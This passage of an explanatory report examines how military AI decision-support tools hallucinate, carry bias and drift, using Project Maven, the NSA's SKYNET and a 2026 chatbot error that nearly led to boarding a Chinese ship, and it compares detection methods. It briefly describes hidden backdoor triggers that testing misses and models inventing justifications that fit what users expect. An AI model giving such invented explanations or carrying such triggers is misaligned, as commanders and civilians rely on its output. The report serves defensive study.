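# Detecting and limiting hallucination, bias and drift in military AI decision-support systems

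## What military decision-support systems do and how they go wrong

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give a human decision-maker assessments, recommendations or predictions. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such systems to summarise reports, recognise objects in imagery, propose targets and draft plans. The output can present unfounded claims as fact (hallucination), err repeatedly in the same direction or against the same people (bias), or become less accurate as conditions change from those reflected in the data the system was built on (drift). These errors matter because a decision to use force may depend on the output.

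Computers have helped military staffs for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Older tools like this follow fixed rules and return the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. This lets them handle photographs and free text, for which rules are hard to write, but nobody can check them by reading a set of rules.

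Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The distinction can blur in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Policy has mostly focused on autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen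 and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

### Uses, and the place of the human decision

Summarising is the most ordinary use. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it did well and kept the essential points through several rewrites in other lengths and formats. The trial covered only a handful of documents and used a model that is now several generations old, so it shows that the technology suits the task but does not provide an error rate. In an intelligence unit, an analyst would read such a summary and decide what to pass on.

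Image-recognition software marks objects in pictures or video. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to run such software on drone footage that analysts had until then reviewed manually. The analyst decides whether an object marked as a vehicle is a vehicle, and whether it matters.

Some systems also nominate targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a typical case, in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, then returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks again, this time for options that use only aircraft and weapons already on station. The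 revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a new damage estimate. The commander, with a military lawyer, then weighs the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

In planning, the system drafts courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander. During DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Not all of the AI plans would have worked, and someone has to check all ten to find the bad ones, so the total time saved is less than the difference in drafting time.

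In each of these uses, a person makes the final decision, but only after the software has shaped what that person sees. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, sends target information and fire orders to artillery units only after a person approves. An officer can strike a wrong entry off a target list, but would have to go back to the raw material to notice a site the software failed to list or a sentence a summary left out. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, further weakens human approval as a safeguard.

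### Classifiers and language models

Most of these tools contain a classifier, a large language model, or both. A classifier takes an input, such as a patch of a satellite image, and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as "tank", "truck" or "nothing of interest". It usually also gives a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises a flag when the score is above a threshold set by the operators. A large language model learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt.

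Finding a classifier's errors is simple in principle because testers can assemble images whose contents they already know, run the classifier on them and count the wrong labels. The reliability of the count depends on the quality of the image collection.

A language model's output has no such key. A one-page summary may contain thirty claims, and a single wrong one will read as smoothly as the rest. A checker has to split the text into claims and compare each with the source documents, then look for what the summary omitted. The same prompt can also produce different answers. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot gave a longer list of military documents worth summarising, for no apparent reason. The longer list was harmless, but a tester who wants to certify a tool has to run each prompt many times to learn how much the answers vary.

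Decision-support systems are harder to test and check when they perform many tasks. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes early demonstrations of language-model products for identifying enemy units, looking up facts, analysing intelligence, drafting plans and sending commands to uncrewed vehicles, all through one chat window. It is hard to tell which of those tasks the testers covered, and users will tend to use the tool for tasks they didn't. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force says that when the use is narrow, operators still have a fair idea of what the result should look like and can check the machine's work.

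### Hallucination, bias, drift and tampering

A hallucination is a claim that a model presents as fact although neither its sources nor real-world evidence supports it. For instance, a language model summarizing a patrol's report might add an enemy mortar position that the patrol never mentioned. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the US Air Force has run into the problem in trials. Probasco and colleagues also cite research in which language models made up justifications for their recommendations. These justifications fitted what the user expected but were unrelated to how the model had reached its answer. Other research they cite found that such explanations made people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. An analyst who asks the system to explain itself may therefore become more confident in its recommendation without learning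 how the system reached it.

Bias is systematic error in one direction, or error that falls more heavily on some groups, places or options than on others. One example comes from leaked slides dated June 2012, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their movements and use resembled those of known al-Qaeda couriers. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that the agency attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Reporters who cover an insurgency, like couriers, travel to conflict areas and meet people there. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some observers call this result a failure, while others, including the NSA, saw the algorithm working as designed. Both descriptions fit, because the software did find someone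 who travelled like a courier, but its designers had used travel as a proxy for being one. Errors of this kind will fall on journalists far more often than on people whose work doesn't take them to conflict areas, such as shopkeepers.

Uneven data has a similar effect. Probasco and colleagues describe how one sensor can flood the data stream with information from a single area, and how some adversaries hide better than others. A system that relies on this data will show enemy forces concentrated where the sensors collect the most data, even if they are not.

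Drift is a loss of accuracy over time caused by changes in the conditions of use or in the system itself since it was tested. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program had worked well on images from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle from the side. When the testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time. The testers made this change deliberately, but in service such changes happen without warning, when a unit replaces a camera, the season changes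 or the enemy buys new camouflage netting.

The system can change as well. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a cycle of training, use and retraining that continues throughout the model's life. Retraining is the standard remedy for drift, but it produces a new version that the old test results don't cover. A system that learns continuously in the field is even harder to test because it keeps changing during testing.

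All of these failures can happen without anyone intending harm. In tampering, by contrast, an adversary corrupts the system so that it errs to the adversary's benefit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish poisoned training data, false inputs during operations (such as spoofed sensor readings) and hidden triggers, which leave a model behaving normally until a chosen condition occurs. Tampering and unintended failures can produce the same symptoms. Accuracy of 25%, for example, might result from a new sensor angle or a decoy. However, the search for the cause differs. Testing on representative data that has not been tampered with should reveal hallucination, bias and sensitivity to changed conditions, but it can entirely miss a hidden trigger because the test data does not contain the trigger.

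### Measuring accuracy

Measuring error requires ground truth, meaning independently established facts to compare a system's outputs with. Two measures describe how well a system flags items. Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the system says they are, and recall is the share of the real items that it finds. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a system that flagged every building in a city as military would have perfect recall but very low precision.

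Precision also depends on the base rate, a factor outside the system that measures how common the thing being sought is among everything examined. Suppose a system examines 10,000 sites, of which 100 are military. It finds 90% of the military sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military sites | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other sites | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
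| All sites | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so more than five flags in six point at something that is not military. The figures "finds 90%" and "5% false alarms" don't show this because they leave out how far ordinary sites outnumber military ones. Here, 5% of the ordinary sites is many more than 90% of the military ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all sites labelled correctly, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 95% here, while a system that never flagged anything would score 99%.

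Precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the base rate. If half the sites were military, the same system would have a precision of about 95%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% at the original base rate would raise precision to about 65%. If a reviewer with the same error rates checked all 585 flagged sites, about 81 military and 25 other sites would remain, raising precision to about 77%, assuming the reviewer's errors were independent of the system's. A reviewer who works from the same blurred image, or who tends to agree with the machine, would improve precision much less.

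The same arithmetic applies to SKYNET at the scale of a country. The slides give a false-alarm rate of 0.18%, across about 55 million phones, when the system missed half the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that this could mean about 99,000 people wrongly flagged. More training data cut the rate to 0.008%, which would still wrongly flag about 4,400 people. The slides don't give the total number of real couriers, but suppose there were 1,000 and the system found 500. Couriers would then make up about 0.5% of the people flagged at the first rate and 10% at the second. These figures describe the method and do not count people harmed. The NSA's analysts looked at the top of a ranked list, and how the agency used the results remains unclear.

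A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Claims given 80% confidence, for example, should be right 80% of the time. Testers check this by grouping outputs by stated confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. The Air Force missile program was badly calibrated. It reported 90% confidence but was right a quarter of the time, and Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy. An operator can work around a tool that is often wrong if it also reports low confidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong labels, and that automatic ways to detect such failures generally do not yet exist.

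A change in the base rate is enough to spoil calibration. If the testers of the site-finding system had used a collection in which half the sites were military, they could have accurately reported that 95% of its flags were right. In the field, where one site in a hundred is military, the same software would be right in only 15% of its flags.

### Why ground truth is scarce in war

All these measures depend on knowing the right answers. For SKYNET, the NSA had seven known couriers. Its analysts left out each one in turn, trained the model on the other six and checked whether it found the missing one. Patrick Ball, a data scientist quoted by Nextgov, objected that the assessment would be worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records used to train it. The procedure described in the slides avoids this fault. But with only seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the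 measured recall by 14 percentage points. The analysts also assumed that none of 100,000 randomly chosen phones belonged to a courier, which was probably close to true, but they could not check it.

Their other evidence was that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, which they took as a sign that they were on the right track. This shows that the software's results matched the agency's earlier suspicions in those 21 cases, but not whether the suspicions were correct.

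Data are scarce partly because adversaries hide their most valuable equipment, so pictures of Chinese or Russian air-defence missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Some events are also rare. Probasco and colleagues estimate that a forecasting model could draw on hundreds of past uprisings at most, and they cite a review that found few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. The problem is worse for plans, because a commander carries out one course of action and never learns how the others would have gone.

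Even after a strike, the facts may arrive late or not at all. The attack can destroy the evidence, the site may lie in enemy territory, and the military may classify whatever it learns. Investigators may visit a site that the system flagged, but hardly anyone surveys the thousands it passed over, so missed targets go uncounted and recall can only be guessed. Establishing who died also takes staff, and in 2026 Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the civilian-casualty assessment team at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one. Where nobody investigates, a site flagged by mistake can stay in the records as a correct identification, and a later version of the model may learn from it.

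## The false report about a Chinese ship, and how invented claims are detected

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials investigated the report and found that its author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

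### From a chatbot's answer to a boarding party

According to CNN's account, summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the error began with an analyst at US Special Operations Command who queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and gave an answer about what the ship was carrying. Before sending this answer out, the analyst had AI rewrite it in the usual format of an intelligence report.

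The second use of AI, to reformat the answer as an intelligence report, probably did as much harm as the first. Many readers would want to check an answer in a chat window because they would know it came from a chatbot. The same sentence under the usual headings of an intelligence report looks like the work of an analyst who has read the sources, even though reformatting added no evidence.

Preparations were well advanced when the officials intervened. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two of four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and one other source said military aircraft were in the air. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the operation stopped before anything happened on the water and that the ship continued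 its voyage.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". This is one person's judgement, and an earlier case gives some reason for caution about it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. The affair damaged relations but did not lead to fighting. It also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake about a ship's cargo without AI. Boarding a ship by force during a regional war would have been riskier than the 1993 inspection, but nobody can say how China would have reacted.

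### What is still unknown

The whole account rests on four anonymous people who spoke to CNN. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters where the intelligence about the manifest originated, responded to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their articles are not additional evidence.

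In a letter, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called the episode a "potential AI-hallucination" and called for inspectors general to investigate. They cited public reporting as their basis, so the letter is not independent confirmation either. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

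Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial product or a system built for the government. The use of classified signals intelligence from government databases suggests a tool connected to those databases, since an ordinary public chatbot has no such access. The underlying model could still be commercial. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products. The model's identity matters for detection because error rates vary widely between models and some detection methods need access to a model's internal workings.

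It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. CNN reported that it "inaccurately identified" the material. The Maritime Executive went further, saying that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", while the senators qualified "hallucination" with "potential". The Straits Times blames the chatbot in its article but the analyst in the summary line above it. These descriptions allow for at least three different failures. To illustrate them, suppose that the ship was carrying vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use.

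- The chatbot may have invented the cargo, reporting centrifuge parts when no document mentioned anything similar.
- It may have misread a real entry, taking "vacuum pumps" to mean equipment for enrichment.
- It may have accurately repeated a false source, such as an intercepted conversation in which somebody lied or guessed.

Only the first two would be hallucinations, because the sources did not support the output, but the report would look the same to a commander in all three cases. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the public accounts don't explain how officials established that the report was wrong or what prompted them to check. The accounts mention only intelligence related to the manifest, so it isn't certain that anyone had the manifest itself.

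No one can calculate an error rate from this case. The Maritime Executive reports that sources told CNN comparable errors had happened before. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

### Why language models guess

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this training leads the model to make some false statements even if the text contains no errors. They compare writing true statements with an apparently easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Anyone with a model that wrote only true statements could also use it to sort statements, by checking which ones it rates as probable. So where sorting is unreliable, writing must be too. Under their assumptions, the error rate in writing is at least about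 twice the error rate in sorting, less correction terms that are often small.

A standard example is a person's birthday, which follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date cannot work it out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then according to this argument the model will give false answers for at least about a fifth of them.

Developers train models further after this stage and could in principle teach them to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by declining to answer. Guessing is the better policy even when *p* is 0.01, as it is for a student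 taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

Training can also reward models for sounding confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. As a result, models come to overestimate how likely they are to be right.

In a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI illustrated the effect of scoring by comparing two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column below deducts nine points for each wrong answer, for reasons explained after the table.

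| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −651 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −212 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the usual measure, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, which an intelligence officer should avoid because of those errors.

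The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change the scoring of existing benchmarks and state the rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

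which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, at 0.75 it costs three, and at 0.9 it costs nine. With *t* at 0.9, a model that is 80% sure would lose a full point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5).

Both models in the table would have scored higher under the nine-point penalty by declining every question. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the models weren't told about a penalty, and telling them is an essential part of the proposal.

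In reverse, the formula gives the right threshold as *c*/(1 + *c*) when a false report does *c* times as much harm as a true one does good. For a routine summary, *c* might be 1 and the threshold 50%. For a report that could send a boarding party onto a Chinese ship, *c* might be 999 and the threshold 99.9%. But to show with 95% confidence that a model is right at least 99.9% of the time, testers would need about 3,000 realistic cases with known answers, and the model would have to get every one right. Testers are unlikely to have that many cases, because known answers are scarce in intelligence work.

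Abstention scoring also has a more basic limit, because it encourages a model to decline when its confidence is low but has no effect on errors made with high confidence. The argument about rare facts in training data is also less relevant to the ship, whose cargo in spring 2026 was probably not in any training data, so the chatbot had to work from the material it retrieved. The incentive to guess matters more here, since a model that has learned always to give a definite answer will also give one when a cargo entry is ambiguous.

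### Checking each claim against its source

The most direct way to find an invented claim is to look for it in the source. A person or program splits the text into individual claims and checks each one against the passage cited for it. The passage may support the claim, contradict it or not mention it, and the checker flags any claim without support.

The one-sentence conclusion about the imagined vacuum pumps can be split into four claims: the ship is carrying pumps, the pumps are of a type suitable for enrichment, the buyer has ties to a weapons programme, and the pumps are therefore meant for that programme. The manifest might support the first claim, and an intercept might support the one about the buyer, but no document would support the last claim, which is an inference. A checker who compares the whole sentence with all the documents at once might accept it because every document is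 about the right ship.

Language models often cite sources that don't support what they write. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that splits answers to medical questions into statements and compares each with the cited web page. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it gave, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The program agreed with a panel of doctors in 88% of cases, which makes it useful for screening, but it is wrong too often to be the final check on a report that could lead to the use of force.

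Source checking cannot reveal that the source itself is false. It also misses omissions, because it checks only the claims in the text. A summary of the manifest might leave out the line showing that the pumps were going to a cannery, and every remaining claim would still pass.

### Asking repeatedly and comparing the answers

When there is no source to check an answer against, a tester can ask the model the same question several times. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. They should still agree in meaning if the model has a solid basis for them, but they tend to differ in meaning if it is guessing.

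Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their method collects a number of answers, typically ten, and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "The ship is carrying pumps" and "Its cargo consists of pumps" would share a group despite their different wording. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is

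*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i* and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that four of ten answers about a cargo describe pumps, three describe machine tools, two describe medical equipment and one describes nuclear components. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 1.28. If nine answers described nuclear components and one described pumps, the entropy would be about 0.33. For ten answers, entropy ranges from zero, when all have the same meaning, to about 2.30, when all have different meanings. An alarm threshold of 0.6 would flag the four-way split but not the nine-to-one split.

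The formula uses only the shares, not the true cargo, so nine wrong answers and one right one produce the same 0.33 as nine right answers and one wrong one. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the entropy is zero, and the error looks like the most reliable output possible. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly limited their claims to arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next. A consistent error can come from a false statement that is common in the training data or from a misleading document that the model reads each time.

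Models can make high-confidence errors even when they have the right information. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that small changes to a prompt could make models give wrong answers, with high certainty, to questions they could answer correctly under another prompt. Repeating one prompt ten times would not reveal such an error, but phrasing it ten different ways might.

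Ten answers are also a small sample. If a model gives the nuclear answer 90% of the time, the chance that all ten answers give it, and the test shows no disagreement, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while an older measure that ignored meaning scored 0.69. The models tested are now very old, and results for semantic entropy on newer ones have been less favourable.

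### Reading signals inside the model

As a model produces text, it computes thousands of numbers for every word. A probe is a small program that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score. To build one, researchers label the true and false claims in a set of text, record the model's numbers at each claim, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. They can then run the probe while the model writes, with little extra computation.

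Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations in long answers. With Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, their probe reached an AUC of 0.90. Semantic entropy reached 0.71 on the same task and took much more computation, because the model must answer repeatedly. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, which they had not been trained on. This suggests that the signal they detect inside the model is fairly general, though mathematical problems differ greatly from cargo manifests and intercepts.

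A military user can apply a probe only with access to the model's internal numbers. That access is possible if the model is open and runs on government computers, or if the vendor cooperates. Someone who uses a commercial model through a chat window sees only the text. It is therefore impossible to say whether the ship analyst could have used a probe.

Published results may overstate how well all these types of detector work. In many studies, researchers judged answers by counting how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could count as a hallucination. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) rescored established detectors with a measure closer to human judgement, and the performance of some fell by as much as 45.9%. They also found that checking only the length of an answer could rival some sophisticated methods.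 A defence buyer should ask who labelled the test answers before giving much weight to a vendor's score.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check a draft against its sources for unsupported statements. This is quick, needs no access to the first model's internals, and can cover every claim in a report that a tired officer would skim. How well it works depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

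Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate checking model may therefore share more errors with the model that wrote the report.

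Detectors are also unreliable on hard cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected summaries on which existing detectors had disagreed and asked human experts to label them. The best detectors were right only about half the time. That figure is a poor guide to average performance because the examples were chosen to be difficult, but a subtle misreading of a cargo entry would probably be difficult too.

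When a second model checks a report, the documents it is given matter at least as much as the choice of model. It has to start from the original material, because a model given only the finished report can assess only whether it is plausible and well written, and the report about the ship evidently seemed plausible to its readers.

### How often models hallucinate, and what a detector adds

A model's measured hallucination rate depends on the questions testers ask and the denominator they use. In 2025, OpenAI tested o3, then its leading reasoning model, on PersonQA, its benchmark of questions about public figures. o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for the older o1. The newer model made more claims overall, so it produced more correct ones and more false ones.

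In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This matches the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues with *t* at 0.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, the best result at the time. On the other 47%, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. The 88% can accurately be called its hallucination rate, but it gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions (0.47 × 0.88). The questions were hard and the model had to answer from memory, so neither figure predicts how often it would misread a document.

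Answering from sources is closer to what analysts do. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and The Maritime Executive is probably right that recent frontier models make things up less often. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that access to sources solves the problem.

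Even a good detector leaves people with claims to check and errors to find. Suppose a unit's AI-assisted reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 might catch 70% of the false claims while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. It would raise 130 flags, 35 of them correct, and miss 15 false claims. Reviewers would read about four flagged claims for each error they found, compared with about 20 if they read every claim. But the 870 unflagged claims would still contain 15 errors, and readers might trust those claims more because they had passed a check.

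### Which method could have caught the ship report

The answer depends on which error the chatbot made.

| What went wrong | Check against source | Repeated answers | Internal probe | Second model with the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invented a cargo that no source mentioned | Very likely to catch it | Likely, if the answers varied | Fairly likely | Likely |
| It misread an ambiguous entry in the same way each time | Likely, if the checker knows the goods | Unlikely | Uncertain | Only if the second model reads the entry differently |
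| It accurately repeated a false source | No, without independent evidence | No | No | No, without independent evidence |

Checking claims against the source performs best in this comparison and is closest to what the officials did. According to CNN, they "dug deeper" into the report shortly before the operation. The analyst or a colleague could have checked the same material before the report went out. If the error was an invention, they would not have needed an advanced detector, because a person looking for the nuclear components in the cited material would not have found them.

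A misreading of the manifest would have been harder to detect. A checker who finds "vacuum pumps" in it has to know that many industries use them. An intelligence officer may not know this, and a language model may fail to apply the fact even if its training covered it. The useful check is to ask what else the goods could be for, preferably by putting the question to someone who knows the trade and has not seen the chatbot's conclusion.

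The low base rate of such cargo was another reason to doubt the report. If one ship in 10,000 on these routes carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot wrongly reports such parts on one innocent ship in 1,000, it will produce about ten false reports for every true one. These numbers are invented, but the real base rate is surely low, so a report of such cargo needs confirmation from a source that the chatbot did not use.

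These methods only help if someone does the checking. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results (Defense One, 2026). According to Schuler, CNN also found that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

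### What intelligence sourcing standards require

The US intelligence community does have general standards for analysis, which it adopted because of human errors. After the community wrongly assessed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring the new Director of National Intelligence to set standards for analysts and review their work. Two directives, both issued in their current form in 2015, contain most of the rules that are relevant to the ship report.

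Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite their sources so that readers can trace a statement to the original reporting. Analysts must also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access to the information, its age, its possible bias and the risk of deception. The citations make claim-level checking possible, but somebody still has to follow them and compare each statement with the original reporting.

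That difference matters more when software writes the citations. A human analyst who cites an intercept has normally read it. A chatbot can attach a real reference number to a sentence that the cited document doesn't support, and anyone who checks only that each paragraph has a citation will miss the error. The medical study by Wu and colleagues found many such mismatches.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, to separate underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, and to consider alternatives. In the imagined case, an analyst would have had to write that the manifest listed pumps, that the link to a weapons programme was an inference, and that the pumps might have been for a factory. A commander reading this would have seen how little evidence there was for the conclusion.

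A chatbot's answer doesn't fit neatly into the directive's categories. It isn't underlying information, because the chatbot observed nothing, and it isn't the analyst's judgement until the analyst has worked through the evidence. It is safest to treat the answer as a lead. The analyst would use it to find documents, then write the assessment from those documents and cite them, without using the chatbot's conclusion as evidence.

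Directive 203 also assigns percentage ranges to words of probability. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. It separates likelihood from confidence, which is how solid the basis for a judgement is, and bars analysts from putting the two in the same sentence. An analyst might judge a weapons cargo likely but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one intercept. A language model can reproduce this vocabulary perfectly without being calibrated, so "very likely" in its output can't be taken to mean 80% to 95% unless testers have checked its calibration.

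It is not publicly known whether the ship report included the citations and caveats that the directives call for, or whether anyone reviewed it before it went out. If it complied on paper, the directives should also require a second person to open the cited sources in AI-assisted work. If it did not, the existing rules may have been adequate, and the failure was that people ignored them. The investigation that the senators requested could establish which of these happened.

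The senators' letter sets a higher standard than either directive. It calls for tradecraft strong enough to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", IANS reports. Neither the detection methods nor human review can guarantee that. A narrower, achievable rule would require someone other than a report's author to check its decisive claim against the original sources and look for independent confirmation before forces act on the report. For the ship, that claim was a single statement about its cargo. Labels on AI-generated passages, which some have proposed, would help the reviewer decide where to start.

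## Project Maven and the loss of accuracy when conditions change

Image-recognition software produces far too many detections for an officer to check each doubtful one against its sources, as they could with a report about a single ship. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced recognition models for Project Maven, gets millions of detections a day, according to its director's speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). The error rate can rise while each detection still looks ordinary. Maven is the best-documented case, because within a few years its users took it from deserts to jungle and then to snow.

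### From drone footage to the Maven Smart System

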